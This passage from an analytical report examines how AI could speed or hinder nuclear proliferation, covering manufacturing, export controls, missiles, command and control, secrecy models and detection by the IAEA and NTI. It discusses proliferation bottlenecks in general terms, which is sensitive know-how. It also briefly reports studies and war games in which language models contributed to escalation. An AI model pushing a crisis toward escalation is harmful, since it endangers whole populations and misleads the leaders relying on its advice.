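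Materials cause similar problems. Two batches of the same material are never quite identical, and a supplier may change its process or go out of business. MacKenzie quotes a source who says the documents were never exact enough to guarantee that another team could reproduce a weapon. Factory workers learned to supply what the documents left out.

Inspection does not catch every mistake, because checking some properties means destroying the part. For those properties, a factory has to trust its process and its workers. Computer-controlled machine tools reduced the need for skilled machinists but did not remove it. For one delicate check, engineers tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye.

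Image-recognition software has improved enormously since then, and AI could plausibly help with inspection. The software works best when engineers can train it on many examples of good and bad parts, which an established weapons factory may have but a newcomer lacks.

### What export controls can stop

Governments try to keep the most capable manufacturing equipment away from weapons programmes. Exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on common rules, which cover certain machine tools, measuring instruments and special materials as well as nuclear equipment.

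In the 1980s, when controls were loose, Iraq bought manufacturing and measuring equipment from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Sweden and Japan. Authorities intercepted some purchases, but MacKenzie says the buying campaign largely succeeded. Iraq also had plenty of computing power and a thorough collection of published literature and software relevant to weapons.

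Iraq still had no finished weapon design by 1991, after producing at least five versions that an American weapon designer judged primitive but steadily improving. MacKenzie quotes an analysis that calls the lack of skilled people Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel". Buying machines therefore did not make up for the lack of people who knew how to use them. Iraq was still making progress when war interrupted the programme, so this is evidence of delay and not proof that it would have failed.

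In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control dual-use equipment, which has both civil and weapons uses, partly because of what inspectors had found in Iraq. A buyer today would probably find the same equipment harder to get. Controls can also make equipment that gets through less useful, because a secret buyer cannot easily ask the manufacturer to train its staff or repair a fault. AI might replace some of that support, which would make it more important to stop the equipment itself.

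AI does less to remove the need for the equipment. A workshop can use a model for advice on getting better results from an ordinary machine, but every machine has physical limits to its precision. Kemp's argument about basic centrifuges is a reason not to expect too much from the controls, although they should be a greater constraint on programmes that need better performance or more centrifuges.

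### The debate over 3D printing

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. In 2015, Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* that such machines might help countries obtain nuclear weapons. Grant Christopher raised the problem that 3D printing poses for export controls in the same year, and Volpe returned to the subject in 2019. Allison and Herzog, who draw on Christopher's and Volpe's work, think a programme might print parts it could not import, and might do so in smaller, less conspicuous buildings.

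The concern is that a digital file can carry some of a machinist's skill. Once an expert has worked out how to make a part, other people can repeat the process with a copy of the file. AI could also prepare files and adjust the 3D printer when something goes wrong.

In practice, a design file does not contain everything needed to make a part. Two printers may produce slightly different parts from the same file, and workers usually have to finish and inspect metal parts after printing. The programme also needs a suitable printer and materials, both of which governments can control, and no printer can make fissile material.

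Ten years after the first warnings, the experts in Bajema and Zarka's study expected only modest gains. They thought developing states might benefit more than established nuclear powers, by automating repetitive work in which people often make mistakes. Bajema and Zarka also see a longer-term risk that 3D printing, robotics and AI together could help a programme overcome a lack of unwritten know-how and operate in less space.

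The printed body of the Aires Tide test vehicle suggests that 3D printing has become useful to an advanced weapons programme. Nobody has shown publicly that it lets an inexperienced programme make parts it could not otherwise make.

### Robots and automated factories

Robots are the most direct way for stronger AI to affect physical work. A model that controlled machine tools, robot arms and measuring instruments could make a part, measure it, adjust the process and try again without waiting for a technician. If it could do this reliably, it would gain practical experience, and the argument that AI lacks tacit knowledge would be much weaker.

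Factories have used robots for decades, but mainly to repeat the same movements on identical objects. A small weapons programme would need them to do many different jobs, each only a few times. Engineers would spend much of their effort setting up the robots and dealing with unexpected faults. Bajema and Zarka point out that new AI systems may also require tacit knowledge, because staff have to learn how to work with them.

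The American weapons laboratories were still working on such automation in 2026, when the Genesis Mission challenges included automated control of experiments. Much work therefore remains even for organisations with money and expertise, though this is not a measure of what the best robots can do.

Hazardous materials make automation both more attractive and more difficult. Robots do not get radiation sickness, but radiation can damage their electronics, and people cannot easily repair a robot that breaks down in a contaminated room. A mistake can also ruin material that took years to produce, so managers would want to see a robot work reliably on substitute materials first, which takes time and equipment.

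At present, a state that could build a highly automated weapons factory would already have a strong industrial base, so it would be among those that least need AI. That would change if capable general-purpose robots became cheap and common, because a poorer state could then buy physical labour almost as easily as it can now buy access to an AI model.

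## Delivery systems and command and control

A state that has built a nuclear device has a usable weapon only if the device fits an aircraft or missile, survives the journey to its target and stays under the leadership's control.

Aircraft are the easiest delivery system to start with. The United States used modified bombers in 1945, and many states already own aircraft that can carry a heavy bomb. Missiles are faster and harder to shoot down, but they need a smaller and lighter weapon than the one the Livermore physicists designed. The delay that delivery adds to a programme therefore depends on whom the state wants to deter. North Korea already had missiles that could reach its neighbours when it first tested a nuclear device in 2006, but it did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017.

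### What slows missile programmes

A missile's engines have to burn tonnes of fuel within minutes without exploding or losing thrust. Most long-range missiles also need several stages that separate and ignite in flight. The guidance system has to measure the missile's motion and correct its course while the engines are still running, because small errors grow afterwards. A missile that is drifting sideways at one metre per second when its engines stop, and then coasts for 30 minutes, will miss by very roughly 1.8 kilometres. The warhead of an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at about seven kilometres per second, and its shell has to protect the contents from intense heat and vibration.

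Engineers can do much of the work of designing a missile on computers, including writing guidance software and predicting heat and stress. AI should help with this work for the same reasons that it helps with weapon design. But engineers still have to obtain or build the engines and sensors, some of which need an export licence, and fire the engines on the ground to find faults that the calculations missed. Re-entry is difficult to reproduce on the ground. The University of Utah is part of a $16 million project, funded by the NNSA, to simulate hypersonic flight and temperatures too high for a laboratory (University of Utah, 2025). A new missile state could also run simulations, but it would have few measurements to check them against.

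Flight tests show whether a missile's parts all work together. The United States has had its Minuteman III missile since 1970 and still test-launches unarmed missiles taken from its operational fleet of about 400, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Unarmed ICBM Launch as Trump Ponders Nuclear Tests* reports. A newcomer has even more to learn from such tests. A missile that works only half the time has a one in eight chance of passing three tests in a row, so three successes are weak evidence that it is reliable. Its chance of passing ten in a row is about one in 1,000. AI could help engineers learn more from each flight and avoid some failures, but a government that wants to know how often its missile works still has to launch it repeatedly.

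Some states avoid much of this work by getting missiles or designs from abroad. Pakistan, for example, based its Ghauri missile on North Korea's Nodong. AI helps a state with such a supplier less than it helps one that has to develop a missile alone.

### The Aires Tide test vehicle

The most detailed public example of AI in this kind of work is Aires Tide, the American flight test vehicle described earlier. The NNSA (2026) announced it on 24 June 2026 as a proof of concept. The agency said its laboratories had developed the vehicle "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than with traditional manufacturing. It also reported two successful flight tests in May, in which scientists dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet over an army test range in Utah.

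Engineers used AI to plan the vehicle's internal structure, including where to put its sensors and power equipment, and to make it more resistant to heat and stress, according to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026). Livermore also used AI to optimise the payload, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL*. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, described in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* how his team connected the AI to its simulation software. If engineers wanted a structure that would hold the payload in place without overheating, the AI ran simulations, compared the results and offered several options. Engineers would otherwise have spent much of their time setting up these simulations by hand.

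This sort of help would be useful in a missile programme, but outsiders cannot check how much time or money it saved. The NNSA gave neither a dollar figure nor the baseline for its comparison. Sandia Lab News says the team designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, which normally takes about two years. That is about five times faster, not seven, though the two figures may cover different parts of the work. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the laboratories have data for comparing cost and time, but he did not give the numbers.

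Some of the time saved probably came from 3D printing, which produced the vehicle's body as seven nested pieces in less than six days. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, the flight lead for a smaller titanium test vehicle credited 3D printing with making production "fast and cost efficient". If printing alone would have cut the work on Aires Tide from two years to one, AI would account only for the cut from twelve months to five, a speed-up of 2.4 times instead of almost five.

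The flight tests were also less demanding than the announcement might suggest. SIGNAL Media reports that the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon and recovered one of them. Even without air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres per second. An intercontinental missile's warhead re-enters at about 16 times that speed, with some 250 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The drops could test the vehicle's stability and sensors, but not whether it would survive re-entry from space. Sandia Lab News describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator not meant for production.

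### What a newcomer could copy

A state without such laboratories could copy the method more easily than it could match the result. Commercial AI models and engineering software are widely available, and a competent team could connect them much as Turner's team did. With less computing power it would examine fewer designs, but a programme that needs only one adequate design may not need to examine thousands. AI would help most with the structure of a re-entry vehicle and its resistance to heat and vibration. Aires Tide had only basic flight controls and was dropped from a balloon, so it is poor evidence of whether AI would help with rocket engines or long-range guidance.

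The laboratories also had wind tunnels, a test range and two of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Turner's team relied on a government manufacturing centre because it found that private companies could not print the body at the size and speed the team needed. A newcomer could make a similar body more slowly by ordinary methods, but would lose much of the saving. Turner said getting the laboratories to share designs and files was one of the project's main challenges. A secret programme that keeps its teams apart could find this even harder.

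Past test results are harder to copy than equipment. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that AI will help the oldest nuclear powers with weapon design more than other states, because they have the most test data. The same is probably true of missiles, since a country with decades of flight records can check an AI's predictions against them. Among newcomers, states with civil space programmes are therefore likely to gain the most, because they already have rocket engineers and flight data.

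### The always/never problem

A government that can deliver its weapons must also ensure that they always work when ordered and are never used without authorization. Specialists call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. The political scientist Peter Feaver treats this "always/never" requirement as a problem of balance, and many measures that strengthen one kind of control make the other harder to maintain. If a government stores its warheads apart from its missiles and gives only the leader the launch codes, a rogue officer will struggle to use a weapon, but an enemy might disable the whole arsenal by killing the leader or cutting communications.

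Letting more commanders launch nuclear weapons makes retaliation after a surprise attack more likely, but it also raises the risk of an unjustified launch. Suppose the leader has a 60 per cent chance of surviving such an attack and being able to give orders. If five commanders also have authority to launch, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one commander can retaliate is 97 per cent. But if each has an independent 1 per cent chance of launching without good reason during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is almost 5 per cent. In an essay for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they give lower-level commanders this authority early in a crisis.

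Rich nuclear powers can ease the conflict between keeping weapons usable and keeping them under control by building protected communications with many backups. In the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, Narang contrasts the United States, which has such systems, with regional powers that may be unable to build them. Some of these powers also cannot risk their weapons failing in a war, so they may loosen their controls as a crisis gets worse, which raises the risk of accidental or unauthorized use.

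Even a rich country has to keep testing its nuclear delivery and command systems. The United States regularly rehearses launches and checks the links that carry orders to its missiles. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the detailed results are secret, and that the official calculation of weapon reliability leaves out the performance of the command system. The overall chance that an order would reach a weapon and the weapon would work is therefore unknown. A new nuclear state would know even less about its own systems until it had run many exercises.

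### Could AI make control cheaper?

There is less evidence about AI uplift for command and control than for any other stage of a weapons programme. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, observes that researchers have studied how states manage nuclear weapons far less than why they acquire them. The most direct theories of nuclear management date from the years just after the Cold War. Writing on AI and nuclear command mostly concerns states that already have large arsenals, so conclusions about newcomers are largely inference.

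AI looks most useful for routine work. In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Long sees little risk in using it for logistics and maintenance, such as predicting when equipment will fail or updating encryption keys. A new nuclear state with few trained staff could use the same tools, which might make its arsenal safer and cheaper to run. Long thinks AI might help prevent errors like those the US Air Force made in handling nuclear weapons in 2007. AI could also reroute messages after an attack has damaged a network, but the state would still have to pay for radios, cables and protected command posts.

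Warning of an attack is a harder problem. American warning systems already process satellite and radar data largely automatically. Long suggests that AI could combine these data with records of past missile launches, and expects the added risk of false alarms to be modest. A newcomer may have no warning satellites, few radars and hardly any launch records, and better software cannot pick up a launch that no sensor has detected.

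False alarms could also be a greater danger for a new nuclear state. If a system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, its operators will face one about every three years. Nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about immature or poorly tested systems in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They cite a 1983 incident in which a partly automated Soviet system wrongly reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A new nuclear state would have an untested system and officers with little experience of its mistakes.

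Many potential nuclear states are also close to their likely enemies, so their leaders would have little time to check a warning. When India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI. Faster analysis might give a leader a few more seconds, but hardly enough time to question the result.

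AI advice on whether to launch would be even riskier. There have been few nuclear crises for a model to learn from, and Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which language models contributed to escalation. A leader under pressure might also accept a machine's advice too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Experienced staff can challenge bad advice, but a new nuclear state would have few of them.

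### A less safe arsenal, sooner

Command and control need not delay a first weapon, because a government can build a bomb before deciding who may use it. AI could later affect how soon leaders consider their forces ready to deploy. Without AI, they might wait until officers had trained, tested the communications and rehearsed their procedures. If software seems to handle much of this, they may put weapons on alert sooner, before anyone knows whether the controls work.

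A new nuclear state might also be tempted to automate part of the launch decision. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that states will accept riskier automation when they fear an enemy could destroy their ability to retaliate. A state with a handful of weapons and a powerful enemy has good reason to fear this. The paper adds that a regime worried about a coup might use automation to limit control to a few trusted people.

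The Soviet Union had similar concerns when it built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how operators would switch the system on in a crisis, and sensors would then look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the system detected one and could not contact the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Long explains that the Soviet Union lacked both a clear line of succession and trust between its civilian leaders and the military. Soviet engineers built Perimeter during the Cold War, so a newcomer would not need a frontier model to build something similar, though modern AI might make such a system cheaper or more appealing.

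Leaders might also hope that automation would make their threats more believable, because no person could hesitate at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using an imaginary crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO. In all three groups, they found some evidence, though not consistent, that automated nuclear threats were more credible or effective than threats that people would carry out. But the public also thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use. Russia has thousands of warheads, so the results may not apply to a new nuclear state with a few unproven weapons.

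Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that cautious government bureaucracies would be slow to use machine learning in nuclear operations, and that well-designed automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time. They were writing before chatbots made AI familiar to most officials. Their point about bureaucracies also fits established nuclear powers better than a small, secretive programme, where few people may have the knowledge or authority to object.

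## Hiding a programme and detecting it

A programme with enough material, a sound design and good engineers can still fail if another government discovers it too soon. Vulnerable states that pursue the bomb in secret, which Narang calls "hiders", have to finish before anyone can stop them. Avoiding discovery is a separate bottleneck for these states, and AI could ease it just by speeding up the work.

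Suppose inspectors and foreign intelligence services have a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret programme. A programme that needs eight years has a 17 per cent chance of finishing undetected. If AI cuts the work to five years, that chance rises to 33 per cent, even with no improvement in concealment. If AI also lets the programme employ fewer people, and this lowers the yearly chance of discovery to 10 per cent, the five-year programme has a 59 per cent chance of finishing undetected.

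AI could also help those trying to detect a programme. If the programme takes five years, they would have to raise their yearly chance of detecting it from 20 to 30 per cent to bring the odds of secrecy back down to 17 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a faster programme is easier to keep secret, because there are fewer years in which to detect it.

### What happens after discovery

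Allison and Herzog count four clear cases since 1991 in which outsiders uncovered a secret nuclear effort that had gone beyond basic research: Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors dismantled its programme. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in an airstrike in 2007. North Korea built the bomb anyway. Libya, which is not on their list, gave up its programme in a negotiated settlement.

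Discovery therefore gives other governments a chance to act, but they may act late or not at all. Iran has faced the widest range of responses: sanctions, a negotiated limit on its programme and two rounds of bombing.

Iran's undeclared enrichment and heavy-water facilities came to light in 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, an article by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. About four years passed between the discovery and the first UN sanctions. The council widened the sanctions three times by 2010, and the United States added its own, which cut Iran off from trade with many other countries.

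The 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but it later collapsed. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, this time because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the programme's three main enrichment plants.

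Iran had declared those plants to the IAEA, so the attackers did not need to find a secret site. A hedging state may therefore provoke an attack even if it does not hide its programme.

The bombing also made Iran's programme much harder to monitor. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, gives these dates in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, its Persian text of the IAEA's November 2026 report.

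A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli strikes again hit Iranian nuclear sites. In June the United States and Iran negotiated a memorandum that required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, officials said in AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran's foreign minister says fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire. Talks have since stalled over the uranium. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate it, and Iran refuses to send it abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

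Reports from December 2026 disagree about whether the war is over. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes the June memorandum as having ended it. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* describes it as ongoing, with an American naval blockade in force and commercial ships under attack in the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump has said he does not need a deal and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel has a new government.

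The IAEA does not know how much of the enriched uranium survived, although it has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. This reflects missing information and is not evidence of a weapon.

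The IAEA has never inspected one of Iran's declared enrichment plants, at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

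The strikes seem to have interrupted production. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But inspectors can no longer track the material Iran had already made, which it would need for a quick route to a weapon. If Iran can still use that material, the main tasks left are a little more enrichment and the weapon work. Iran would then resemble the hedging state in the earlier example, for which faster weapon work shortens the whole programme.

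The diplomatic consequences of exposure have also changed. In September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). A future proliferator with a veto-holding ally on the council might worry less about UN sanctions than Iran had to in 2006, and more about an air attack.

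### A model of concealment against detection

If AI helps both proliferators and detectors, the outcome depends on which side improves faster. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this race. Its central quantity, which they call the Relative Advantage Index (RAI), is a subtraction:

RAI = P − D

P stands for proliferators' ability to pursue a weapon without discovery, and D for the world's ability to detect them. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, where a negative value means that detectors are ahead. The points have no unit. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect a general view among specialists that detection currently has the advantage.

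P then follows a logistic curve, which rises steeply at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling, here set at 120. After t years:

P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g is 0.23 for slow AI progress, 0.33 for medium and 1.19 for fast.

D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve monitoring only after a shock. The United States built its first spy satellites because of Cold War fears, and the discovery of Iraq's programme led to broader inspection powers for the IAEA. In the ordinary case, D gains five points in year three and four more in year seven. Allison and Herzog also model a "moonshot", a heavy early investment in detection that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six.

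A further formula turns the index into a chance of detection:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detection is close to 100 per cent if detectors are far ahead, 55 per cent if the two sides are level, and 10 per cent if detectors are far behind. It doesn't fall to zero because some programmes will always come to light by luck or through a leak. The moonshot also raises the 0.4 figure to 0.6, so the same change in the lead has a larger effect on the chance of detection.

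The last step is the risk integral, which gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years:

R = ∫ λ × (1 − chance of detection) dt, from year 0 to year 10

Here λ is the rate at which states start secret attempts, 0.05 a year, or one attempt somewhere in the world every 20 years. At each moment, the integral multiplies that rate by the chance of missing an attempt, and it adds up the results over the decade.

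In another version of the model, weak detection leads more states to try. As P comes to far exceed D, λ rises to as much as four times its normal value. The table gives R for each combination.

| Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Slow AI | Medium AI | Fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detection | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Heavy investment in detection | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary detection, more states tempted | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
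| Heavy investment, more states tempted | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The expected number of undetected attempts, R, can be greater than one, so it is not a probability. Allison and Herzog convert it to one with the formula 1 − e^(−R), which gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt when R is 0.40, and a 76 per cent chance when R is 1.44.

They conclude that early investment in detection would remove nearly all the risk if AI progress is slow and about half if it is medium. If progress is fast, early investment would barely help unless weak detection is also encouraging more states to seek nuclear weapons. In that case, it would cut the expected number from 1.44 to 0.90, because a narrower gap would deter some of those states. If progress is fast, they put more hope in controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

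### What decides the model's results

The chance of detection changes so sharply when P passes D that the results depend almost entirely on when that happens. With ordinary detection, P passes D after about 6.3 years with slow AI, 4.4 years with medium and 1.1 years with fast. From then on, undetected attempts accumulate at about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. Multiplying this rate by the years left in the decade gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, which almost exactly match the first row of the table.

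Without the extra temptation, the highest possible result is 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45, which would require detectors to be far behind for the whole decade. The result of 0.40 therefore adds little to the assumptions behind it. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer if we assume one attempt every 20 years, a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and a detection lead that disappears after 13 months.

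The same check explains why heavy investment fails against fast AI, delaying the point at which P overtakes D by only about four months. After all three upgrades, D reaches only 82 while P is rising towards 120, so detectors can never catch up. If Allison and Herzog had set the ceiling on P at 80, detectors would have regained the lead by year six at the latest. Their sensitivity tests used ceilings from 100 to 140, all above 82.

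Nobody has measured P, so the growth rates are also assumptions. The fast rate comes from the observation that some AI capabilities double every seven months. Applying it to P assumes that the whole process of building a bomb in secret improves as fast as AI models do. But a model that can write longer programs does not make an enrichment plant smaller or make material accumulate faster. The ceiling accounts for such physical limits only late in the race, when P is already far above D.

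The estimated rate of attempts has a firmer, though still thin, basis. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance a year of starting a secret programme, which gives 0.05 attempts a year in total. They compare this with the four programmes discovered in 34 years, or about 0.12 a year. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, lowers the historical rate to 0.06, while adding Libya to the original four would raise it to about 0.15. These rates also leave out any programmes that were never discovered, which are the ones the model is about.

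Escaping detection also does not guarantee a weapon, as Libya's failure shows. The model leaves out the chance that a hidden programme fails for reasons other than detection, so it overstates the number of new nuclear states.

The article also has a sign error in its second equation, an early version of the detection formula, and again in its first appendix. Taken literally, the second equation makes detection least likely when detectors are furthest ahead, and makes fast AI safer than slow AI. The fifth equation, given above, has the correct sign and fits the published results, so a reader who wants to rebuild the model should start there.

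The starting point is harder to defend. Allison and Herzog say they set the formula to match a detection rate of about 90 per cent, the IAEA's target when it monitors nuclear material. But with their starting index of −30, the formula gives more than 99.999 per cent. A 90 per cent rate corresponds to a lead of only about five points, which proliferators would overcome within about 15 months even with slow AI. Correcting the mistake could therefore make the results more alarming. The IAEA's target is also for detecting when a state diverts a significant amount of material, so it is a poor guide to how often anyone finds a secret plant.

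The formula also does not support the article's policy claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk with fast AI. Once detectors are far behind, that change lowers the formula's chance of missing an attempt from 90 to 85 per cent, which cuts the risk by about 6 per cent.

In their defence, Allison and Herzog say they intended the index as a heuristic, a simplified framework for thinking about the race, rather than a prediction. They say analysts lack the data to give its inputs proper probabilities. They also acknowledge that real decisions to seek the bomb depend on alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, which they left out to isolate the effect of technology.

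This is a reasonable defence of the model's structure. Its builders argue that when concealment improves quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size. That holds in the fast scenario because an upgrade in year three arrives almost two years after P has overtaken D. The advice to invest early does not depend on the exact numbers. But 0.40 and 1.44 are not forecasts, and the model cannot settle whether AI favours hiding or finding, because the growth rates its builders chose determine the answer.

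### Searching trade records

The most concrete evidence that AI can help detect hidden nuclear programmes comes from work on trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, spent two years on a pilot project with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), which supplied the data and engineering skills. The project tested whether machine learning could find suspicious nuclear trade in publicly available information. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* summarises the results.

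The software prepared the data and helped analysts map networks of companies across millions of transactions. In a baseline study of more than four million records, machine learning produced 50 new leads for people to review. Automating the data preparation saved hundreds of hours and helped the team find twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work had. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the entities the team had identified to an export control list.

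A list of fifty leads is useful because a small team can investigate them all. Illicit deals are a tiny share of world trade, so even a fairly accurate program can produce more false alarms than analysts can check. A program that wrongly flagged one record in 1,000 would produce about 4,000 false leads from four million records.

The ten listings are good evidence that some of the suspicions were sound, since a government reached the same view. But the summary does not say how many leads turned out to be innocent, and nobody can know how many guilty companies the software missed. NTI was also assessing its own project. It suggests that proliferators may in future be unable to evade detection, which goes well beyond what a pilot can support. Its own findings mention uneven data and regional differences in trade patterns.

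Searching trade records works best against a programme that buys a lot abroad, as Libya's did. It would find less in a country that makes its own equipment, which Kemp thinks most states could do for a basic centrifuge. If AI helps a state make more parts at home, there will be fewer purchases for software to find. But making parts at home tends to take longer than buying them, and the parts tend to be worse.

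### Satellites and test-ban monitoring

AI also helps analysts with satellite pictures. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, and some carry sensors that can detect heat from reactors or enrichment plants. Analysts cannot study every picture closely, so software that picks out changes at a site saves them much work. Allison and Herzog report early promise in combining AI with heat images, but add that identifying nuclear activity with software alone is still difficult, partly because states try to disguise it.

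Satellite images can show activity at a nuclear site without showing its purpose. The IAEA could not visit Iran's bombed sites, so it bought commercial satellite images. They showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the Isfahan complex where Iran is believed to store enriched uranium, and activity at the enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow. The agency said it could not confirm the nature or purpose of the activity without access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

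An AI system might have spotted the vehicles sooner or noticed a pattern in their movements, but it could not have determined what they carried. Faster image analysis is most useful when it helps inspectors decide where to go next, but much less so if the state will not let them in. In November 2026 the IAEA was still asking for access to Isfahan, and cited the vehicles as a reason for urgency.

Nuclear tests are easier to monitor in one respect, because an explosion sends signals around the world that no government can block at its border. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, is not yet in force, but its preparatory organisation already runs a global monitoring network. Allison and Herzog report that the organisation uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining data on vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the air and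 sea, and traces of radioactive material. It aims to detect one-kiloton explosions, which are small by nuclear standards, at least 90 per cent of the time.

Better test detection would do little to stop a state from building its first bomb, because a state that is ready to test already has a device. But test monitoring can show how far a programme has come.

### AI at the IAEA, and why it arrives slowly

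The IAEA is using AI mainly to improve its monitoring of places it can already observe. Software reviews surveillance images and video and flags anything unusual for an inspector to check. The agency is also using digital twins, computer models of a facility that inspectors can compare with the real facility's operations. Drones can work in areas that are dangerous or hard to reach.

These tools could free inspectors from hours of routine viewing, and footage is harder to overlook when software monitors it constantly than when it is stored for later review. But the tools need cameras, plant data and permission to operate. The IAEA has all of these in most states with civil nuclear power, so AI could make it harder to divert material from a declared plant. A secret plant has no IAEA cameras, and the agency has had no access to Iran's bombed sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA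 to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

Even where states cooperate, a promising algorithm may wait years for approval, because an inspected state may fear that new sensors will expose commercial or military secrets. The IAEA also has to validate its tools thoroughly, since its findings can lead to sanctions or war, and a government could easily dispute an accusation based on a program's output that nobody can explain. National intelligence agencies can move faster. They already use pattern-recognition software on trade, financial and shipping data, and often pass what they learn to the IAEA.

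Funding is a further obstacle to detection. Commercial demand pays for the general AI models that a proliferator might use, but few customers want a device for detecting secret enrichment, so governments have to pay for it. Allison and Herzog consider this work underfunded. Inspectors also benefit from commercial demand, since they can buy the same models and satellite images as everyone else. The funding gap is widest for specialised sensors, which have no commercial market.

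Allison and Herzog propose a joint programme in which governments, inspectors and technology companies would offer prizes for new inspection tools, work together on sensors and speed up the move from prototype to use. They also propose that the IAEA regularly review whether to adopt new techniques, and that groups of willing states try them first. These trials could shorten validation and show other governments that the tools would not leak their secrets. The states that inspectors worry about most are unlikely to volunteer, so the IAEA would still have to persuade them to accept the tools after the trials.

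## What tests of AI models have found

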